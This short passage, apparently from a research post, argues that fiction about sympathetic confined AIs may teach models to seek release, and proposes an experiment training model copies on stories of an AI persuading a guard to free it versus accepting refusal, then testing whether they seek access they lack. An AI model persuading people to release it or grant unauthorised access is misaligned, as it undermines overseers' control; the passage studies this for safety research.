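Stories about sympathetic prisoners could influence models more than stories about Skynet do, if models imitate characters who resemble them. Ava and Samantha are attentive and good at conversation, as developers want an assistant to be. A model might also learn from such stories that an AI in a locked room is expected to ask for help.

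The method of *Story Imprinting* could test how these stories affect models, using fairly few resources. Researchers could train one copy of a model on stories in which a polite AI persuades a guard to release it, and another on stories in which the same AI asks, is refused and accepts the refusal. They could train two more copies on the same stories with human prisoners instead of AIs. Each copy would then get a long task that would be easier with access it lacked, and a person who could grant that access. If the stories about human prisoners influenced the models as much as those about AIs, removing science fiction from the training text wouldn't solve the problem.
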